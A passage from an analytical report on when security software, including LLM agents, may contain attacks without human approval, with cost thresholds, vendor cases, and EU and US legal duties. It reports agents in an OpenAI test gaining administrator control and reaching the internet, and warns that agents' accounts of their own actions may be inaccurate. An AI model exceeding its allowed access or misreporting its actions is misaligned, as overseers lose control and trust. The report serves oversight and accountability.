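The events at OpenAI suggest that a human decision is not enough. On 27 June, two weeks before the compromise, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took a software server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet through another flaw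 in the same software. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

An automatic pause on 27 June would have caused little disruption even if the alert had turned out to be harmless, because pausing a test doesn't interrupt any customer's service. It might not have prevented the attack, though, since people would still have decided when to restart.

### When acting first pays

The choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that an attacker has compromised the target, L the extra loss from waiting for a person, and C the cost of wrongful containment until somebody reverses it. Waiting has an expected cost of pL, and acting first has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Acting first therefore pays when

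pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

The formula resembles the earlier thresholds for escalating an alert, but L is smaller than the total damage from a missed attack because it includes only the damage caused by the machine waiting. It excludes anything the attacker has already stolen, since acting immediately would not recover it.

The figures in the table are invented. The first payment-server row assumes that an outage costs $100,000 an hour and lasts five hours.

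| Situation | C | L | Act first if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Payment server | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% |
| Payment server, with the mistake reversed in 15 minutes | $25,000 | $50,000 | 33% |
| Payment server that an attacker may be about to encrypt | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | 9% |

The machine should isolate the laptop even when the alert is probably false. For the payment server in the second row, it should wait even at 80%, because the expected cost of acting is $100,000 and the expected cost of waiting is $40,000. The last two rows show that a SOC can't decide this from a list of important servers, because the better choice for the same server may be to wait during one attack and to isolate it immediately during another.

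A good on-call analyst reduces the harm from both delayed and mistaken actions, since she can approve correct ones and reverse wrong ones sooner. If both harms grow in proportion to time and she is equally quick at both tasks, the threshold for acting first stays the same, but the benefit of acting first falls to a sixth when the wait drops from an hour to ten minutes. A SOC with reliable night cover therefore has less reason to accept the risks of automatic containment than one with nobody on duty overnight.

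The calculation also assumes that containment works. Isolating the finance employee's laptop at 02:10 would not have closed the attacker's session abroad. If isolation prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold for isolating the laptop would rise from 1% to 9%.

### What the rule takes for granted

p has to be calibrated, so that about 95 of every 100 cases scored at 95% are real attacks. Poor calibration hardly matters for the laptop, because the machine should isolate it at 60% as well as at 95%, but it matters a great deal for the payment server. If the software reports 95% for the server but is right in only 60% of such cases, it acts when it should wait, at an average net loss of $170,000 per case.

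Software can also underestimate p when it judges each event separately. SANS notes that the agents' early probing in the July attack appeared as low-confidence events, none serious enough to escalate. It recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no employee has any reason to use. Anyone who tries one is very probably an intruder, so the attempt can justify an automatic response without any estimate from a language model.

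C stays low only if someone notices the mistake and can undo it, using a tested rollback procedure like the one described earlier. An automatic time limit helps because the laptop reconnects even if everyone has forgotten about it. But the laptop also reconnects if the attack is real and nobody has responded, so the system should keep paging people before the limit expires. Some mistakes also make it harder to undo others. For example, if the machine disables the account of the only administrator on duty, nobody may be able to restore the other disabled accounts.

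The third assumption, that errors don't affect many machines at once, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a faulty update to a detection rule isolates 2,000 laptops, and the helpdesk can release 50 an hour. Employees wait 20 hours on average, and the last waits 40. If the original $200 was the cost of a two-hour interruption, the average cost is now $2,000 per laptop, or $4 million in total. The threshold for each laptop rises to 9%, but the software still uses 1%.

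A low threshold can cause trouble even when the detector works as intended. The filter in the first section passed on about 10 real alerts and 1,000 harmless ones a day. If each alert concerned a different laptop, automatic isolation would prevent about $200,000 of losses a day and cause about the same amount of disruption. Although it would break even, it would cut off a thousand employees every day, and the company would probably switch it off within a week.

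A SOC can limit this damage by capping the number of automatic actions, for example at ten isolations an hour, and paging someone when the software reaches the cap. But ransomware may also hit many computers at once, so the cap could block necessary actions during a fast and destructive attack. One compromise is to set a higher cap when two independent detectors agree.

### Automatic containment in use

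Microsoft already sells containment that doesn't need approval. Its "automatic attack disruption" connects signals from several security products and, once its confidence level is high enough, can block a network address, isolate a device or disable a user account. Microsoft limits isolation to devices involved in the incident, sets a time limit and lets analysts release a device at any time. For critical machines it uses narrower blocks that are meant to stop an attack from spreading without interrupting work, which lowers C.

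Customers can exempt particular user accounts and network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection. That advice is reasonable for most computers, but a payment server with a 91% threshold may be a sensible exception.

In a post on its newer device-isolation feature, Microsoft says that it keeps the threshold for isolating a device at 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 isolations should involve a real attack. The company's own figure is far stricter than the 1% threshold for the laptop, so the system presumably leaves many probable attacks to people. A supplier has good reason to be this cautious, since one error in its software could affect thousands of customers at once. The 99% is also only an average, so the wrong isolations could all come in a single burst, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

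The post describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. The first severe alerts came at 09:23:20, and the laptop was off the network 128 seconds later, at 09:25:28. The system spent 102 of those seconds analysing the alerts and choosing a response, and the rest carrying it out. That is impressively fast compared with a person, but nearly five times as long as CrowdStrike's fastest breakout. The 128 seconds also exclude the time between the user opening the malicious file, at some point after 08:30, and the first severe alert, which may have been up to 53 minutes.

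Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords and establish lasting access. Nobody can know whether that would have happened, because the attack stopped. A single case that the vendor chose to publish also can't show how often such isolations are necessary.

Microsoft reports an older case in which attackers tried to use a stolen account to encrypt other computers about half an hour after their activity began, but its software had already contained the account. The attackers came back later the same day with other accounts. Containment gave the defenders time, but people still had to find out how the attackers were obtaining the accounts.

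Microsoft's description of the system mentions "advanced AI models", which could include many techniques besides LLMs. Whether an LLM chooses the response affects how the system can be tested. When a conventional detector triggers a fixed action, engineers can replay past incidents and count how often the action would have been wrong. An LLM that chooses the response may also pick the wrong action or target, and may respond differently to the same incident the next time. For an LLM, p therefore has to be the probability that this particular action on this target is right. About 69% of GPT-5.2's containments in OpenSec were correct, which would be enough for the laptop but not for the payment server in the second row.

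Microsoft's system falls between these two types because it selects from a short list of actions. A newer product may go further. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the July launch of an agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. The description "AI-powered" does not make clear whether a language model chooses the response or only gathers evidence for a fixed one. A buyer should ask which it is and request error rates for whichever part makes the choice.

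### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

On Saturday 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, had blocked employees because their passwords had supposedly leaked. One administrator who was blocked describes the morning in *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025). The audit log showed that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had forced the account to sign in again at 05:01 UTC, about a minute after it first appeared in the organisation's systems. Entra ID also listed the account as risky because of leaked credentials. Resetting the password cleared the block.

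Microsoft explained the cause in a statement to affected customers, which the administrator quotes. On 18 April the company discovered that it had been mistakenly storing some users' short-lived login tokens in its internal logs. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised. It had found no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

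Some details remain unclear. Microsoft dated the alerts to 20 April, a day later than the administrator's log. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that Microsoft blamed the newly installed component, while TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* notes that customers received different explanations. Microsoft said it had logged the tokens of "a small percentage of users" but gave no number, so the cost of the lockouts can't be calculated.

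Nothing in Microsoft's explanation involves generative AI. Conventional software was enough to lock out people at many companies in one morning.

Microsoft's staff chose to cancel the tokens, a sensible precaution that only required users to sign in again. The harm came when software treated the resulting alerts as evidence of an attack and blocked the accounts. A SOC that links several automatic responses can create a similar fault if one response sets off the alert that triggers another.

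Requiring approval for each block probably would not have prevented the lockouts. An administrator reviewing one request would have seen a Microsoft warning about leaked credentials and had little reason to reject the block. Someone who saw dozens of unrelated accounts flagged within a few minutes would have been much more likely to suspect a fault. For this kind of error, a cap on blocks that stops the software and alerts a person is probably better protection than individual approvals.

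### How much freedom to give the machine

Most SOCs still seem to require human approval before AI acts. In a survey by Darktrace, 14% of security professionals said AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation. Another 70% said it can act with human approval, 13% that it only makes recommendations and 2% that it plays no part in decisions. Darktrace sells security software that can respond to attacks by itself, so it has an interest in presenting the remaining 86% as potential customers.

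The categories are also rough. A SOC that isolates laptops automatically but requires approval for servers could choose either of the first two answers, and one that uses conventional automatic containment may not count it as AI. Among executives, 18% reported high autonomy. Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate what their organisations have deployed, which is plausible, but the executives may work at different companies from the other respondents.

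People who favour full autonomy argue that attackers are already too fast and too persistent for human defenders. According to an opinion piece in SC Media, an AI agent can try thousands of actions, rule out the routes that fail and keep working on the others, whereas a human attacker can't keep this up for days. If attacks speed up further, L will grow, and the threshold will fall even for expensive servers. Full autonomy would also cover the nights and weekends when a small SOC has nobody on duty.

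But speed is only one term in the rule. If p is poorly calibrated, a faster machine makes the same mistakes sooner. A SOC can also reduce L without letting a machine decide anything during an attack. According to skybrian's extracts, the priorities Hugging Face listed after the July intrusion included short-lived credentials, narrower access between systems and faster detection. If a stolen credential expires after ten minutes, waiting twenty minutes for a person allows much less damage.

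The opposite position is that a person should approve every action. This protects against confident errors like those in OpenSec, and somebody who knows the business may notice that the "attacker" is an employee on a business trip. It also prevents a machfrom shutting down the company's payment system overnight without anyone noticing until morning. However, when no analyst is available, requiring approval leaves the attacker connected. For an ordinary laptop, that is hard to justify if isolating it by mistake costs a few hundred dollars. Approval also does little good if the person on duty doesn't understand the alert, as may have been the case with on-call staff at OpenAI on 27 June.

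The evidence best supports bounded autonomy, with limits set in advance as in Ghanem's envelope. A SOC could reasonably start by letting a tested detector revoke an ordinary employee's sessions or isolate a single laptop, with a time limit, an hourly cap and an immediate page to the analyst on duty. An LLM could gather evidence for that analyst, but the published error rates don't yet justify letting it choose the targets. Actions on servers would still need human approval unless the SOC had worked out the costs for a particular kind of attack.

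Critics can fairly object that the limits will be wrong for some cases, and that managers will tend to widen them after every quiet month. In the 02:10 incident, the rule that the duty manager had to approve locking the manager's account was probably wrong. Suppose that locking the account would delay payments at a cost of $50,000, while an attacker could use it to approve a fraudulent payment of $1 million. The threshold for locking it is then only about 5%, so the machine should probably act first, even though the account seemed too important to touch. It would be better still for the software to hold only new payments above a certain amount until the duty manager responds.

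## Who answers for the decision, and what do laws and standards require?

When a SOC lets software act within preset limits, some decisions move from the analysts on shift to whoever set the limits. If the software locks the wrong account, several people and companies have contributed to the mistake. Regulators usually pursue the organisation. How it shares the blame with its staff and suppliers depends mainly on its contracts and records.

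### One wrongful lockout and one missed intrusion

Suppose the company in the 02:10 incident pays an outside firm, a managed-service provider, to run its SOC with an assistant from a software vendor. In the first case, the finance employee really is travelling, but the model's report leaves out her booking. At 02:19 the analyst approves disabling her account, so she can't release a payment at 08:00 and the company owes a €40,000 penalty. In the second case, the automatic closure described earlier, the model closes the alerts at 02:11 although an attacker has access to her account, and the attacker reads her mail for three weeks.

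| Party | Wrongful lockout | Missed intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Approved it, and answers for checking what was on the screen in the time available | Never saw the alerts, so had nothing to decide |
| Manager who set the permissions | Chose who could approve at night and how many requests each analyst handled | Let the model close alerts without review |
| Organisation | Pays the penalty and restores the account | Answers to regulators and to the people whose data the attacker read |
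| Managed-service provider | Answers to its customer if its analyst ignored the agreed procedure | Answers to its customer if it had promised human review |
| Software vendor | May answer if the product should have displayed the booking | May answer if the product performed worse than the contract promised |

The log records the analyst's name for the lockout but no name for the missed intrusion. An inquiry that starts from the log will tend to blame the analyst for the lockout and nobody for the intrusion, even though a manager chose to let the model close alerts.

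In most legal systems, an employer answers to outsiders for mistakes its staff make at work, though it may still discipline them. After the Capita breach, the ICO fined Capita plc £8 million and Capita Pension Solutions £6 million. Capita Pension Solutions handled data for other organisations' pension schemes, so a managed-service provider can face a fine as well as claims from its customers.

Claims against the vendor are harder because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so it would not help a company recover a late-payment penalty.

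### When the reviewer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. An analyst with 90 seconds per approval request is in this position. The log records her click, but not that a manager halved the shift or that the vendor's report omitted the booking.

Shielding reviewers from all blame may lead them to rely too much on models. Some of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed named a weaker sense of responsibility as a cause of over-reliance. It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they could see and change. The analyst would answer for ignoring a travel booking on the screen, but not for missing one that the report left out. The manager would answer for permissions and staffing.

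When an analyst wrongly approves a lockout, the SOC can test the cause by showing the same screen to five colleagues who don't know the outcome, with the same time limit. If four of them also approve the lockout, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause than the analyst's carelessness. Five people are too few to prove this, but the test is easy to run.

Official guidance supports assigning responsibility beforehand. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and the five other agencies named earlier, advises organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. It also warns that when several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. In the lockout, for example, one agent may have failed to find the booking, or another may have left it out of the summary.

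Contracts can settle several questions before an incident. The contract with the managed-service provider should state:

- which actions the provider may take without calling the customer;
- whether it may let a model close alerts, and who can change that setting;
- how quickly it must report a suspected incident, so that the customer can meet its legal deadlines;
- who keeps the decision records, and whether the customer can still get them after the contract ends.

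The vendor's contract should cover availability and require notice before the underlying model changes, so the SOC can repeat its tests. In October 2026, five national cyber agencies published advice on AI usage limits, which ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* summarises. The agencies recommend reserving capacity for cyber defence and incident response ahead of routine office work, and they want operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual procedures ready in case the AI becomes unavailable.

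A contract can move the cost of a mistake to a supplier, but it generally can't remove the organisation's own duties to a regulator. An indemnity is also worth little if the supplier can't pay.

### Is a SOC assistant high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

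These duties would suit a SOC well, but awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. An analyst can know about the bias and still approve a wrong recommendation, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use in Annex III. The list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, these components directly protect physical infrastructure or people's health and safety, and components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify".

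The European Commission's draft guidelines apply this distinction to specific systems. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the high-risk systems include those that detect anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures, but not those that monitor the cybersecurity of an energy company's networks. A system is high-risk only if its operator is also a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so the same product may be high-risk at one company and not at another.

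A typical SOC assistant, which searches logs, groups alerts and proposes containment, is therefore probably not high-risk, even at a power company. This is less certain for some products.

A product that watches for intruders and also monitors the stability of the grid is not "solely" for cybersecurity. An agent that can isolate the computers controlling a water plant is harder to classify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property, and wrongly isolating a control computer might do that. Recital 55 suggests that the agent is not a safety component, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and can't override an article. Nobody can be sure how a court would decide.

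ADVANT Nctm, another law firm, notes that classification also depends partly on how the provider describes the system in contracts, instructions and sales material. A vendor that advertises its security assistant as protecting the physical plant may weaken its case for the exclusion.

Annex III also covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Many SOC tools score how unusual an employee's activity is to find stolen accounts. This is probably a security use, but that could change if managers use the scores for discipline. Cuatrecasas reports that the draft guidelines interpret the employment category broadly. It also points out that systems that profile people don't qualify for the exceptions for minor tasks in Article 6(3). However, profiling alone doesn't make a tool high-risk, because those exceptions apply only to uses listed in Annex III.

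A company that repurposes a security assistant to evaluate staff may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the original vendor does not have to hand over technical documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. The company could then have to give a regulator documents that it has no right to obtain from the vendor.

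Regulated products have a separate route into the high-risk category. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier interpretation that put AI security components in wireless devices into that category. The 2026 amendment narrows this route by excluding products that need outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety. This matters more to router manufacturers than to SOCs.

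The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. People are likely to disagree about whether replacing the language model inside an assistant is a significant change.

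The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission's web page about the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. A SOC should check for a final version before relying on the examples.

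Article 4 of the AI Act already applies to SOCs in the EU, whatever category their AI assistant falls into. It requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account their experience and how they will use the system. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### NIS2 and the reporting clock

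NIS2 is the EU's directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health and banking. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations, as well as managed security service providers. National laws put it into effect, so details vary between countries.

Article 20 of NIS2 requires the management body, usually the board, to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Its members can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. NIS2 doesn't mention allowing a model to close alerts, but doing so determines which attacks people see, so a board would struggle to argue that it was a technical detail outside its oversight.

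After a significant incident, Article 23 sets these deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware;
- a final report within one month of that notification, or a progress report if the incident is still going on.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, separately requires an organisation to report a personal-data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

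In the original 02:10 incident, the employee told the analyst by 02:19 that she hadn't created the forwarding rule. If the incident is significant, the safe course is to send the early warning by 02:19 the next morning. The deadline is less clear for the missed intrusion, because the model had all the evidence at 02:10 but no person knew about the attack for three weeks. European data-protection regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. It is unsettled whether a model's analysis can amount to that certainty before any person reads it. Even if the reporting period starts late, a regulator can still penalise the organisation for failing to detect the attack.

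### Does GDPR Article 22 cover an automatic lockout?

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Making the finance employee sign in again almost certainly doesn't qualify, but blocking a courier's account for a week might, because the courier would lose that week's income.

The closest precedents come from outside security. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had made automated decisions under Article 22 when it deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A SOC therefore can't assume that an analyst's click on "approve" takes a decision outside the article. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision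 if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a model's verdict of "compromised account" might also count as a decision if analysts nearly always follow it, but this argument is untested.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Recital 71 includes the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions. That gives a SOC an argument only if such a law applies to it. Until courts settle the question, the cautious course is to keep automatic suspensions short, tell the person what happened and have someone with the authority to reverse the suspension review any objection quickly.

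The 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change these GDPR rules. But in November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 and extending the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours, so a SOC should check whether that proposal has become law.

### What the agencies advise

NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, the incident response guide by Nelson and colleagues, is voluntary for most organisations. Its advice to name in policy who may disconnect equipment applies equally when a model proposes the disconnection. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which KPMG (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, is a preliminary draft with comments due by 30 January 2026, so its wording may change. Its "Defend" section covers the use of AI in cyber defence and, according to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*, highlights the need for human oversight to stay within laws and regulations.

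The six-agency guidance on agents is more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-impact actions and say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it. They also want a person to approve any request to delete logs.

The same guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out much SOC work, because security logs contain sensitive data and containment can halt business operations. Yet most of the same agencies later gave incident response priority for AI capacity, so they evidently expect SOCs to use AI there. An agent with read-only access and an approval gate seems a reasonable compromise, but the agencies have not said it meets their low-risk test.

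In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published a document on AI agents that act outside their operators' control. It contains ten voluntary practices, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the document focuses on AI developers' test environments. The document says its practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, but an ordinary SOC is not its main audience.

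CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, about attackers who use LLM-based tools to automate intrusions, is closer to daily SOC work. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA wants organisations to name the staff who may contain an attack, practise their response plans and preserve forensic evidence quickly. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Naming the decision-maker beforehand should save some of that time.

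| Rule or document | Status | Does it bind a typical SOC? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, with duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Probably not, if the assistant is solely for cybersecurity |
| AI Act, AI literacy | Law, already applies | Yes, in the EU |
| NIS2 | Directive that works through national laws | Yes, if the organisation is in scope |
| GDPR | Law, already applies | Yes, if it handles personal data within the law's reach |
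| NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 | Final guide, 2025 | No |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | No |
| Six-agency guidance on agents | Published May 2026 | No |
| US practices for rogue agents | Published October 2026 | No |

Advice can still have legal weight. A customer can write a NIST guide into a contract, and a regulator may ask why an organisation ignored well-known guidance.

### A record that an outsider can follow

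If the finance employee complains or a regulator investigates, someone who has never worked in the SOC should be able to reconstruct the decision from one record, as in this example from the original incident.

| Field | Entry for the 02:10 incident |
|---|---|
| Evidence shown | Exact copy of the report at 02:13, with the raw records and the list of failed searches |
| Model version | Name and version of the model, its standing instructions and its tool settings |
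| Recommendation | Revoke all sessions on the employee's account, with the reasons and expected disruption as displayed |
| Rule in force | The permission that let a night-shift analyst approve this, and the manager who set it |
| Approver | The analyst's name, role and login |
| Other evidence | The analyst's note of the phone call, with its time |
| Time taken | Report delivered at 02:13, decision at 02:19 |
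| Outcome | Sessions revoked and none left open, with later findings about whether the decision was right |

The record must contain the model's original output, because running the model again may not reproduce the recommendation. De La Cruz and colleagues say a system should not present the model's interpretation as a verified finding. The record should therefore keep the model's interpretation and the analyst's confirmed findings in separate fields.

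An agent's explanation of its own actions is also weak evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga argues that investigators should treat it as a claim to check against logs from the systems the agent acted on. His company has a commercial interest in such investigations, but the point is sound. For example, the login service's log can confirm whether the agent revoked the sessions.

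The SOC should record refusals too, including actions that software blocked and recommendations that analysts rejected. Without these records, an outsider can't tell whether the analyst who approved the lockout regularly turned down bad proposals or accepted everything.

No single law sets a retention period for all these records. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The TechRadar article mentions one AI incident that went undetected for 72 days and another that a company took about four months to confirm, so six months is a sensible minimum for records of routine decisions, even where the AI Act doesn't require it. Records of a serious incident should be kept longer, until any investigation or claim is over. The ICO, for example,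 took more than two years to fine Capita.

Closing an alert needs the same record as a lockout. For the missed intrusion, the approver field would show "none", and the rule field would give the name of the manager who let the model close alerts without review.
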